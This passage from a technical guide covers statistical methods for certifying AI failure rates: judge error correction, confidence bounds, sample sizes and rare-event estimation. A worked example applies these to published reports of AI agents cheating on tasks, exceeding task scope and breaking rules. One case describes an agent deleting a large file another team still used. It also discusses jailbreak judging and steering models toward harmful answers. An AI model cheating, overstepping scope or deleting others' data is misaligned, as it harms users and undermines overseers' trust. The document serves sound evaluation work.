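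In that case, the auditor might do better to have people label a random sample of outputs instead of using the judge. Lee and colleagues derive the conditions under which a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels used directly. By their formula, even a judge that is right 99 percent of the time on both kinds of output helps only if the true rate is above about 1 percent. They also measured seven recent model judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and none was good enough to improve on human labels alone.

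When failures are rare, it takes less work to have the judge screen all the outputs and people check only the ones it flags. In the example, they would read 1,094 outputs, confirm 95 failures, and divide by the sensitivity of 0.95 to estimate a total of 100. The judge's specificity no longer affects the estimate, provided that people don't mark any acceptable outputs as failures, but its sensitivity still does because nobody looks at the failures it missed.

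### How reliable model judges are

Recent measurements vary so widely that an auditor cannot reuse a judge's error rates from another project. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points, with a sensitivity of 87.1 percent and a specificity of 96.8 percent. The specificity was measured on only 94 pairs, so its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 91 to 99 percent. This estimate may be precise enough to correct the rate of a common property, but it is far too imprecise to correct a rate of one in a thousand.

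Judges also err in different directions. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), Claude Sonnet 3.5 wrongly flagged 112 of 678 safe answers from agents with a memory and missed 2 of 177 unsafe ones. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test about human rights, Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they flagged acceptable answers. For certification, missed violations are the more dangerous mistake because they can let a bad system pass. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges did poorly on advice in regulated fields such as finance and better on explicit harms such as violence.

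A judge's accuracy can depend on which model wrote the answers, even within one subject. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Gemma 4 31B grade biology answers from two models. The correction divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which was 0.53 for Qwen 2.5 7B's answers and 0.18 for Gemma 3 12B's. Dividing by 0.18 magnifies any error in the numerator more than fivefold. In one comparison, Fiedler found that using the same judge error rates for both models made the better model look worse, with high apparent confidence. An auditor should therefore measure the judge's error rates on outputs from the system under test.

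Jailbreak attempts are especially hard to judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that people checked 6,642 answers that one automated judge had flagged as harmful, and agreed in only 1,437 cases. Four other judges, all fairly old open models, did little better than chance on a balanced selection of these answers. They would probably do better on ordinary outputs, because every harmless answer in the selection was one that a judge had already wrongly flagged. On some topics the judges were nearly unanimous and wrong, so agreement among them does not guarantee a correct verdict.

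A good judge is useful only if the testing process acts on its findings. The coffee agent's automated gate, which was meant to catch faulty conversations, passed all 100 conversations in a sample where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The gate responded only to breakdowns and a few fixed checks, and did not use the judge's scores. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected fault in 125, but the gate passed all 220. The correction formula cannot fix this problem, because an observed failure rate of zero yields an estimate of zero or less. Auditors can detect the problem by running known failures through the whole process before the test begins.

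Human labels are imperfect as well. When Zhang and colleagues had two people independently label 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with only 8 in common.

### A sample specification

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, show how to certify that a failure rate is below a limit when the judge makes mistakes. They convert the limit on true failures into a limit on flagged outputs:

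converted limit = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × limit

They then lower the pass mark to allow for chance variation in the test sample and in the measurement of the judge's accuracy. If people check every flag and confirm no false ones, the specificity is effectively 100 percent, and the converted limit is the original limit multiplied by the sensitivity. The specification below uses this arrangement for a shop's customer-service assistant.

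| Part | Specification |
|---|---|
| Property | At any point in a conversation, the assistant promises or issues a refund that the shop's written policy does not allow. |
| System | The auditor records the model version and keeps copies of the system prompt and the refund policy. |
| Settings | Temperature 0.7, top-p 1, at most 600 tokens per reply. |
| Tools | Order lookup and refunds, working on a test database that the auditor resets before each conversation. |
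| Prompt distribution | A published generator writes scripts of three to eight customer messages. Group A contains ordinary refund requests, in the proportions of last quarter's traffic. In group B, customers insist, misstate facts or try to trick the assistant. |
| Sample | 2,000 independent conversations per group. The auditor picks the seed after the developer submits the system. |
| Limit and confidence | Fewer than 1 percent of conversations have the property, in each group, with 95 percent confidence. |
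| Judge | A fixed model version reads the whole conversation and every tool call, in a new session each time. Two people check each flagged conversation, which counts as a failure if either of them finds one. |
| Check on the judge | In each group, the judge must flag at least 281 of 300 known failures by this assistant. |
| Missing results | A conversation that crashes or times out counts as a failure. |
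| Pass rule | At most 9 failures in each group. |
| Repeats | One test per version. The certificate lists all earlier attempts. |

If the judge flags 281 of 300 known failures, its sensitivity is at least 90 percent, with 97.5 percent confidence. The converted limit is then 0.9 percent, or 18 confirmed failures in 2,000 conversations. An assistant exactly at the limit would have less than a 2 percent chance of showing nine or fewer confirmed failures. The chance of certifying an assistant that breaks the limit is below 5 percent, allowing for errors in both steps. The second group does not increase that chance, because the assistant has to pass in both.

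The known failures are the weakest part of this design. Natural ones are rare, so the auditor would probably have to produce them by instructing the same assistant to be too generous, and a judge may find those easier to spot. Having people read a random sample of unflagged conversations would offer some protection, but they would need to read thousands to find the few failures that a good judge misses.

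The specification can also fail systems that are within the limit. An assistant that broke the refund policy in 0.2 percent of conversations in each group would pass about 98 percent of the time. At 0.5 percent, half the limit, it would pass about 20 percent of the time, and the auditor could raise that chance only by drawing a larger sample.

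## How many samples are needed to bound a rate

The specification for the shop assistant required 2,000 conversations in each group and allowed nine failures. An auditor can calculate numbers like these before the audit begins. The calculation is simplest when the test allows no failures.

### When no sample fails

Here alpha is not the chance of failing a sound system but the chance of wrongly passing one whose failure rate is exactly at the limit, p. Such a system gets through one sample without a failure with probability 1 − p, and through n independent samples with probability (1 − p)^n. The auditor needs this to be no greater than alpha:

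(1 − p)^n ≤ alpha

n ≥ ln(alpha) / ln(1 − p)

For a limit of 1 percent and 95 percent confidence, ln(0.05)/ln(0.99) is 298.07, so the auditor needs 299 samples without a failure.

| Limit on the failure rate | Clean samples needed, 95 percent confidence | Clean samples needed, 99 percent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 29 | 44 |
| 1 percent | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1 percent | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01 percent | 29,956 | 46,050 |
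| 1 in a million | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |

Lowering the limit on a rate by a factor of ten takes about ten times as many samples, while raising the confidence level from 95 to 99 percent takes only about 50 percent more.

The 95 percent column follows a shortcut called the rule of three. When p is small, n is about 3/p, because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p and ln(0.05) is very close to −3. Conversely, after n samples without a failure, the upper 95 percent bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, so 600 samples without a failure support a claim of "below 0.5 percent". For rates near one in a million, the auditor would usually need a method other than direct sampling.

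A zero-failure test needs few samples, but it rejects many good systems. A system that fails once in 1,000 answers has a tenth of the failure rate that a 1 percent limit allows, but it has a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in 299 samples and being rejected. The auditor can reduce this risk by taking more samples and allowing some failures. Each test in the next table passes a system with a 1 percent failure rate no more than 5 percent of the time.

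| Failures allowed | Samples | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1 percent | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74 percent | 22 percent |
| 1 | 473 | 92 percent | 32 percent |
| 3 | 773 | 99 percent | 46 percent |
| 10 | 1,693 | over 99.9 percent | 77 percent |

The auditor has to choose a row before sampling. If an auditor plans for 299 samples, sees one failure and then extends the test to 473, a system at the limit gets a second chance to pass, which raises its overall probability of passing to 7.6 percent. Auditors who want to look at the results as they arrive need different methods.

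### The Clopper-Pearson interval

Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson extended this reasoning to any number of failures in 1934. If x of n samples fail, the upper bound is the failure rate at which x or fewer failures would occur with probability alpha:

Σ (from k = 0 to x) C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k) = alpha

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n samples fail. When x = 0, only the term (1 − p)^n remains, which gives the zero-failure rule.

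Suppose a test finds three failures in 1,000 conversations, an observed rate of 0.3 percent. If the true rate were 0.5 percent, three or fewer failures would occur about 26 percent of the time, so the data are quite compatible with that rate. At 0.6 percent the probability falls to 15 percent, and at 0.77 percent it reaches 5 percent. The upper 95 percent bound is therefore 0.77 percent, more than twice the observed rate. With no failures in 1,000 conversations the bound would be 0.30 percent, with one failure 0.47 percent, and with ten 1.69 percent.

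A two-sided interval also has a lower bound, the failure rate below which x *or more* failures would be improbable. The usual method splits alpha equally between the two sides. For three failures in 1,000, the two-sided 95 percent interval runs from 0.06 to 0.87 percent.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the two-sided version, which halves alpha and so raises the upper bound. After n clean samples, the bound is 1 − (alpha/2)^(1/n). At 95 percent confidence, 299 clean samples give a bound of 1.23 percent, and an auditor would need 368 to get below 1 percent. An auditor who only needs to certify that a rate is below a limit can use the one-sided bound, but should state this in the certificate, because "95 percent confidence" could refer to either version.

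Nazeri and colleagues also show how the interval changes as samples accumulate. They gave a model the same prompt many times at two temperatures. At 0.7 they saw no harmful answers, so the lower bound stayed at zero. At 1.0 they saw four, and the bounds jumped with each one. A certificate issued just before a jump would look considerably better than one issued just after, which is another reason to fix the sample size in advance.

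### The debate over error bars

AI developers have often published test scores without any measure of uncertainty. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, argued that they should borrow standard practice from other sciences. The paper, published by Anthropic, recommends reporting a standard error with each score. For yes-or-no results this is:

standard error = √(observed rate × (1 − observed rate) / n)

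The 95 percent interval again extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate. The method relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results follows a nearly normal, bell-shaped distribution.

Four months later, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, agreed that evaluations need error bars but objected to this way of computing them for small tests. If a model answers all twenty questions on a test correctly, for example, its observed failure rate is zero, so the formula gives a standard error of zero. The interval then has no width, which would seem to prove that the model is perfect. When the observed rate is close to zero, the interval can include negative failure rates.

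Bowyer and colleagues measured how often the intervals contained the true success rate by simulating 80,000 sets of test results from models with known rates. With 100 questions, the nominal 95 percent intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which are calculated by repeatedly resampling the observed results, also fell short of 95 percent. Small tests matter because good questions are expensive. Bowyer and colleagues cite a set of 510 labelled contracts that cost an estimated $2 million and a test of machine learning skill with only 75 competitions.

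Miller's examples mostly involve thousands of questions, and Bowyer and colleagues accept the normal approximation at that size. The two papers therefore disagree less than the second one's subtitle, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, might suggest. But "a few hundred" is far too low a threshold for safety certification, because the simulations drew success rates evenly from the whole range between 0 and 100 percent, and most safety limits are close to one end.

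If a system fails 1 percent of the time, an auditor who draws 100 samples will see no failures 37 percent of the time, and the normal interval will then miss the true rate. Even 3,000 samples are too few if the true rate is 0.1 percent, because the auditor would expect only three failures, and the nominal 95 percent interval would contain the true rate only about 80 percent of the time. The interval's reliability depends on the number of failures in the sample, which can be very small even when the sample is large.

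Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements, the Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval. The Wilson interval is an approximate formula that remains sensible for rates near zero. The Bayesian interval starts from a prior assumption about which rates are plausible and updates it with the data. Bowyer and colleagues consider Clopper-Pearson intervals wider than necessary, which is a reasonable complaint when the goal is to compare models in a research paper.

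The extra width of the Clopper-Pearson bound is worth having for a certificate. With a one-sided 95 percent Wilson bound, an auditor could certify a rate below 1 percent after only 268 clean samples. A system that fails exactly 1 percent of the time would pass that test 6.8 percent of the time, which is more than the 5 percent the certificate allows. Clopper-Pearson requires 299 clean samples and keeps the chance of this error at or below 5 percent for every possible rate. A Bayesian bound with a flat prior, which treats every rate as equally plausible at the start, is almost identical and requires 298.

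### Why repeated answers to one prompt count for less

All of these calculations assume independent samples from the distribution that the certificate covers. Repeated answers to one prompt usually do not meet this condition, unlike repeated spins of one slot machine. If an auditor asks one question 299 times and gets 299 acceptable answers, the auditor can conclude from the zero-failure rule that the model fails on *that question* less than 1 percent of the time, but learns almost nothing about other questions.

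Many audits use a large number of prompts and take several answers to each. The *within-prompt correlation*, written ρ, measures how much the answers to one prompt resemble one another. It is 0 if every prompt carries the same risk of failure, and 1 if each prompt either always fails or never does. With m answers per prompt, the variance of the observed rate is larger than it would be for independent answers by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

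design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the total number of answers by the design effect gives the effective sample size. If an auditor collects 10 answers to each of 300 prompts, and answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The effective sample size is then 3,000/5.5, or about 545 independent answers.

Taking more answers from the same 300 prompts would hardly help:

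| Answers per prompt | Total answers | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 300 |
| 2 | 600 | 400 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 500 |
| 10 | 3,000 | 545 |
| 100 | 30,000 | 594 |

The effective size cannot exceed the number of prompts divided by ρ, which is 600 here. Three thousand different prompts with one answer each would give an effective size of 3,000.

Miller explains this ceiling by splitting the variance into two parts. One comes from which prompts the auditor drew, and the other from the randomness of the model's answer to each prompt. Averaging m answers per prompt divides the second part by m but doesn't change the first. If the model's success rates on different prompts are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, the second part is twice the first, so ρ is one third. Averaging two answers per prompt instead of one then cuts the total variance by a third, averaging four cuts it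 by half, and no number of answers could cut it by more than two thirds.

The same problem arises when prompts resemble one another. Miller examined a maths test whose 2,500 questions are 250 problems translated into ten languages. Allowing for this grouping raised the standard error for an Anthropic model from 0.86 to 1.62 percentage points, which implies a correlation of about 0.28 between scores on translations of the same problem and an effective sample of about 700 questions. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correct standard error was three times the one that ignores grouping. Prompts that share a template, a source document or a customer scenario probably need a similar adjustment.

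Miller's clustered standard error handles grouped questions by adding up how much results within each group vary together. It still uses the normal approximation, and Bowyer and colleagues found that it also gives the wrong coverage when data are scarce. They prefer a Bayesian model in which each group has its own success rate.

When failures are rare, an audit may find none, and it then provides no information about how failures cluster. If none of the 3,000 answers failed, the auditor would have to guess ρ. The upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.1 percent if the answers were treated as independent, but 0.55 percent if the effective sample were 545.

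An auditor can avoid the guess by treating each prompt as one observation and counting it as a failure if any of its ten answers fails. If none of 300 prompts fails, the upper bound on the share of prompts that produce a failure within ten tries is 0.99 percent. The failure rate for single answers cannot be higher than that share, so the same bound covers it. Although the auditor has collected 3,000 answers, this is the right bound if the model always fails on some small set of prompts and never on the rest, because the nine extra answers to each prompt then add no information.

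### When to add prompts and when to add answers

If new prompts cost nothing, the auditor should use each one once. A program that assembles prompts from a graph, like the one by Chaudhary and colleagues, comes close to this. Prompts that an expert has to write are a different matter. For a fixed budget, the number of answers per prompt that gives the smallest variance is:

m = √( (cost of a prompt / cost of an answer) × (1 − ρ)/ρ )

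If an expert charges $20 per prompt and each answer costs 20 cents to generate and judge, the cost ratio is 100. With a correlation of 0.5, the best choice is ten answers per prompt. A budget of $6,600 would pay for 300 prompts and give an effective sample of 545. If the auditor took only one answer per prompt, the same budget would pay for 326 prompts and give an effective sample of 326. At a correlation of 0.1, the best number rises to 30 answers per prompt.

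This assumes that the prompts come from a wider population that the certificate covers. If the specification covers only a fixed list, such as the 40 questions that a tax office's chatbot must answer correctly, there is no uncertainty about which prompts to include, so more answers to each question will keep improving the estimate for the whole list. The auditor may also want to bound the error rate for each question separately. Showing that it is below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence would take 299 answers to each question, all correct.

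Miller advises against lowering the temperature to make answers less noisy, unless the auditor wants to study the model at that lower temperature. In one of Miller's examples, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly across questions from one third to one. Its average score is 67 percent. At temperature zero the model always gives its more probable answer, which raises its score to 75 percent but increases the variance between questions fivefold. The auditor would then be measuring a different output distribution with less precision.

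### Estimating a whole distribution

Some specifications concern more than one kind of answer. An auditor might sort a support agent's replies into five classes, such as refund, refusal, request for more information, transfer to a human, and anything else, and want to know the probability of each. Priami gives a bound for this case. For one fixed input and c classes, N independent samples will put every observed share within the following distance of its true value, with probability at least 1 − δ:

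√( ln(2c/δ) / 2N )

With five classes, 265 samples are enough to estimate every class's true share to within 10 percentage points at 95 percent confidence. Repeated answers to one prompt are the right evidence because the claim is only about that prompt.

Comparing the distributions for two inputs, such as two wordings of the same request, takes much more data. Priami measures the gap between them by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the class probabilities. This equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two inputs give to any group of classes. A distance of 0.1 means that no group of classes differs in probability by more than 10 percentage points between the two wordings.

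To estimate this distance to within a tolerance τ for M pairs of inputs at once, Priami requires for each input:

N ≥ (c² / 2τ²) × ln(4cM/δ)

The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an observed share is likely to stray from the true one. The chance that one share is off by more than ε is at most 2exp(−2Nε²). Priami sets ε to τ/c, so that the errors in all c classes together stay within the tolerance, and then adds up the chances of error over c classes, two inputs and M pairs. For five classes, one pair, a tolerance of 0.1 and 95 percent confidence:

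N ≥ (25 / 0.02) × ln(20 / 0.05) = 1,250 × 5.991 ≈ 7,490

The auditor needs about 7,500 samples for each wording, or 15,000 in all. The number per input grows slowly with the number of pairs, because M appears only inside the logarithm, and reaches about 13,250 for 100 pairs. Extra classes and tighter tolerances increase it much more. Fifty classes would take just over a million samples per input, and a tolerance of 0.01 with five classes would take about 750,000.

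The bound is valid but requires more samples than necessary. Five classes form only 30 groups, excluding the empty group and the group of all five, and an auditor can apply Hoeffding's inequality directly to each group's total probability. This gives the same guarantee with 1,419 samples per input, less than a fifth of Priami's number. When there are many classes, it helps to merge those whose differences don't matter in practice.

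Neither calculation is suitable for rare harms. With a tolerance of 0.1, a class of dangerous replies could rise from 0.1 percent to 5 percent without the auditor being able to tell. The auditor should set a separate limit for that class and use the Clopper-Pearson bound.

### Applying the methods to published rates

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to report how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8 percent and GPT-6.2 Sol 1.1 percent, compared with 8.0 percent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 percent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another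 team was still using.

A score of 0.8 percent bounds the true rate more tightly when it comes from more runs. The table gives two-sided Clopper-Pearson intervals for three hypothetical run totals, assuming independent runs.

| Runs | Runs with cheating | Observed rate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 1 | 0.8 percent | 0.02 to 4.4 percent |
| 1,250 | 10 | 0.8 percent | 0.38 to 1.5 percent |
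| 12,500 | 100 | 0.8 percent | 0.65 to 0.97 percent |

Only the largest of these samples would support a claim that the agent cheats in fewer than 1 percent of runs. Confidence in the ranking of models also depends on the number of runs. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 percent of runs. With 125 runs per model, that would be about five cheating runs against Astra's one, and two models with the same cheating rate would differ by at least that much, in either direction, about one time in five. With 1,250 runs each, the counts would be about 51 and 10, and two such models would be very unlikely to differ by that much.

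Faisal reports an interval of 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Claude Opus 5.5's cheating rate, about as wide as 140 independent runs would give. The interval is narrow enough to distinguish the model from Gemini 3.8 Flash, which cheated in 62.8 percent of runs, but its upper end is more than six times its lower end.

Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times, so the runs come in groups. If the certificate were meant to cover agents' work in general, the 25 scenarios could never provide more evidence than 125 independent runs at a within-scenario correlation of 0.2, however often Gray Swan repeated them. To certify a rate below 1 percent for work in general, the company would do better to write more scenarios.

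The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did a similar count on its hacking tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* classes a run as cheating if the model went outside the task's scope or broke its rules. The institute calls its figures lower bounds because the automated monitor may have missed some cases. According to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study, GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1 percent), and GPT-5.5 had 54 cheating runs (11.4 percent).

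If the runs were independent, the 95 percent intervals would be about 11 to 18 percent for GPT-5.4 and 9 to 15 percent for GPT-5.5. Two models with identical true rates would show an observed difference at least this large about one time in five. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of this size, AISI would need about 2,300 runs of each model. It would need fewer if both models attempted the same tasks and it compared them task by task, as Miller recommends, because some tasks elicit the behavior more often from every model and that shared variation would cancel out.

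## Estimating events too rare to observe

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million times, and its users receive a billion answers a day. About 1,000 of those daily answers are dangerous. An auditor who tests the model on 10,000 prompts has a 99 percent chance of seeing none.

If each answer fails with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in N independent answers is:

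1 − (1 − p)^N

The chance of at least one failure in N answers is close to N × p only when N × p is far below 1. A model that fails once in a million answers and gives a million answers a day will fail once a day on average, but its chance of failing at least once on a given day is 63 percent. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) treats the two figures as equal in a footnote. If the prompts carry different risks, the auditor multiplies together each prompt's chance of a safe answer and subtracts the product from 1. Many small risks can together make a failure almost certain.

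The zero-failure rule requires about three million samples without a failure to certify a failure rate below one in a million. At 20 cents to generate and judge each answer, that would cost about $600,000. Certifying a rate below one in a billion would cost about $600 million.

### How regulators handle jackpots

As with return to player, a designer can calculate the odds of a jackpot without playing the game. If a machine has five reels of 40 positions, with one jackpot symbol on each, the probability of lining up all five is 1/40^5, or 1 in 102.4 million.

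Britain's Gambling Commission (2021) accepts in *Live return to player performance monitoring of games of chance* that measuring a jackpot's return to player "might not be feasible" because jackpots are so large and infrequent. It advises operators to measure the rest of the game separately and to check whether the jackpots' frequency, distribution and average size are as expected.

Counting jackpots is a weak test. The five-reel machine should pay about ten jackpots in a billion plays, and a sound machine will pay between 4 and 17 about 97 percent of the time. A machine that paid jackpots at half the correct rate would still fall in that range 73 percent of the time. Regulators can accept this because the odds come from the design, and they need the count only to detect gross errors.

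An auditor with access to a language model's token probabilities can do part of the same calculation by multiplying them to get the probability of any one answer. But nobody can list all the harmful answers and add up their probabilities.

The Alignment Research Center has tried to estimate the probabilities of rare outputs directly from a network's weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) start from a known distribution of inputs and approximate the distribution of the network's internal values at each layer, through to the output, without running any samples through the network. Using about as much computation as 5,700 samples would require, they estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a relative error below 30 percent. Direct sampling with the same amount of computation would usually produce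 no examples of such a rare event.

This method is the closest equivalent to a jackpot calculation, but so far it works only for simple networks with random weights. Training gives the weights a structure that the method does not capture, and Wu and colleagues expect that capturing it will require access to the training history. An auditor of a real language model has to use less direct methods.

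### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes the rare event common and then corrects for having done so. The auditor draws answers from a second model, the *proposal*, which gives harmful answers much more often than the model under test. Each harmful answer then counts only in proportion to how much less likely the original model was to produce it:

estimated rate = (1/n) × Σ [p(x_i) / q(x_i)] × h(x_i)

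Here p(x_i) is the original model's probability of answer x_i, q(x_i) is the proposal's, and h(x_i) is 1 if the judge labels the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. The ratio p(x_i)/q(x_i) is the answer's weight.

Take a model that can give only three answers to a certain prompt, two of them harmful:

| Answer | Original model | Proposal | Weight | Expected count in 1,000 draws from the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
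| Refusal | 0.9999 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 500 |
| Harmful answer A | 0.00008 | 0.2 | 0.0004 | 200 |
| Harmful answer B | 0.00002 | 0.3 | 0.000067 | 300 |

With these counts, the estimate is (200 × 0.0004 + 300 × 0.000067) / 1,000, or 0.0001, which is the true rate. Its standard error is about 5 percent of that rate. The auditor would need about 4.3 million answers from the original model to get the same precision.

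The method can fail badly if the proposal rarely produces one kind of harm. Suppose the original model also gives a harmful answer C with probability 0.0001, which raises the true rate of harm to 0.0002, but the proposal gives C only once in 100,000 draws. In 99 percent of audits, C does not appear among the 1,000 draws, so the estimate is about half the true rate and the sample contains no sign of the error. In the other 1 percent, C appears with a weight of 10 and the estimate jumps to about 0.01, or 50 times the true rate. Almost every audit is therefore wrong, even though the estimates are correct on average.

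Mistakes by the judge also matter more than in direct sampling. A refusal has a weight of about 2 in this example, so one wrongly flagged refusal adds 0.002 to the estimate, which is twenty times the combined rate of A and B.

The auditor can still get a valid lower bound. The estimate cannot be negative and equals the true rate on average, so it exceeds twenty times the true rate at most 5 percent of the time. One twentieth of the estimate is therefore a 95 percent lower bound, provided that the judge is right and the auditor fixed the proposal before drawing the samples. In the first example, this bound is 1 in 200,000. There is no matching upper bound, because the proposal may have missed something like answer C.

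Angell and colleagues create their proposal distribution by steering the model under test. They average the model's internal activations over safe examples and over unsafe ones, then add a multiple of the difference between the two averages to the activations as the model writes. They also blend in the original model's token probabilities so that every answer remains possible, though some harmful answers may still be unlikely. In some settings, they steer only the first few tokens and let the original model finish.

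Researchers tested five fairly small open models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always took its highest-scoring token, it answered 1.6 percent of the requests harmfully. When they drew 10,000 random answers to each request, 74 percent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Importance sampling gave similar rates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than this brute-force sampling, and could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

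Angell and colleagues excluded requests for which 10,000 direct samples had found no harmful answer, so this comparison provides little evidence about rates well below 1 in 10,000. Yet some of their estimates are as low as five in a trillion. These depend on the assumption that steering exposes every important way a harmful answer can arise.

They also had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the target. Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, had an estimated chance of about one in a million of giving a harmful answer to a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. When the question asked how to spread such beliefs "most potently", the estimate was 19 percent. A very low rate for one wording is therefore weak evidence that other wordings of the same request are safe, and the auditor also needs to consider how risk varies across prompts.

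### Rare prompts

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies models that always output the highest-scoring token, so all the randomness comes from the prompts. Wu and Hilton tested methods for estimating how often a random prompt would make a model output a particular token. They chose tokens with rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion prompts, and established the true rates by running about 4.3 billion random prompts through each model. They limited the estimation methods to 65,536 runs.

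One approach used importance sampling and searched for prompts that raised the target token's score. The other, *activation extrapolation*, did not need to find such prompts. In its main version, Wu and Hilton split the internal activations from each run into two uncorrelated parts, then combined every first part with every second part. This turned 65,536 real runs into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones. The method is valid if the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other.

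Importance sampling did better than the second approach in these tests, and both beat direct sampling. Wu and Hilton still saw a reason to develop the second approach. For example, a program might output the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code of 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen code, so importance sampling would estimate that code's probability as zero, but treating the codes as random easily gives an estimate of 1 in 2^256.

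The ranking was less secure than it looked because Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates before scoring them, using a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which an auditor would not have. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison without this adjustment. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no triggering prompt and returned zero. Activation extrapolation avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest events. Overestimation is usually preferable in a safety audit, since an estimate of zero might be taken as reassurance.

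Both studies used models with only one to four layers and outputs of a single token, which a developer could simply block. The harms that matter in practice usually come from a whole answer.

Another family of methods, known as *splitting*, breaks a rare event into stages that are each fairly common. Suppose that a model starts to comply with a dangerous request once in 1,000 attempts, and that one in 1,000 of those compliant openings leads to a full set of instructions. An auditor could generate 10,000 openings, find about ten compliant ones, and continue each of them 1,000 times. About ten of these 10,000 continuations would be harmful, so the estimate would be:

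(10 / 10,000) × (10 / 10,000) = 1 in a million

The auditor needs only 20,000 partial generations, but the estimate rests on just ten openings and could be far off. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses this splitting idea. The method samples only from the original model and keeps moving the budget toward partial answers that look more likely to end in the rare event. It needs no proposal distribution, but the auditor still has to recognise promising openings, so splitting doesn't help if harmful answers begin just like harmless ones.

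Parulekar and Liu apply splitting to a model's internal activations instead of its text. Their estimates were less biased than those from activation extrapolation, but more scattered across tokens. They traced some severe underestimates to a poor assumption about how often extreme activations occur. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) offers a more general framework for whole answers. According to Angell and colleagues, its experiments measured the readability of text from a model trained on simple stories, so its value for safety audits is not yet known.

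### Forecasting from the worst prompts

Some prompts are much riskier than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call a prompt's chance of producing the unwanted behaviour its *elicitation probability*. They estimate this for perhaps 1,000 prompts, then extrapolate from the ten highest values to predict the maximum among many more prompts from the same source.

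The prediction relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as record floods. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line between the scores and the logarithm of their rarity. Under this fit, −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

Suppose that the riskiest prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 1 in a million (10^−6), and the riskiest in 1,000 has one of 1 in 10,000 (10^−4). The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. Two more steps give:

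| Number of prompts | Exponent | Forecast for the riskiest prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.0001 percent (measured) |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.01 percent (measured) |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2 percent |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7 percent |

A developer could thus foresee a serious weakness without having seen one harmful answer.

Jones and colleagues tested this on several Claude models from 2024, using automatically written requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They forecast the maximum among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts from samples of 100 to 1,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 percent of the time. They were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, so some must have been very inaccurate.

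Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes a single run of the model to compute. But a model could word the same information in many other ways. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers to each prompt and searched them for a keyword. The forecasts of whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50 percent were correct in three cases out of four.

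A forecast, like a certificate, holds only for the prompt distribution it was based on. Even within that distribution, the line may not stay straight beyond the data. Angell and colleagues also predicted the worst risk among unseen prompts, with good results, but they randomly split rewordings of the same 309 requests into a test set and a "deployment" set, so most of the unseen prompts were probably very similar to tested ones.

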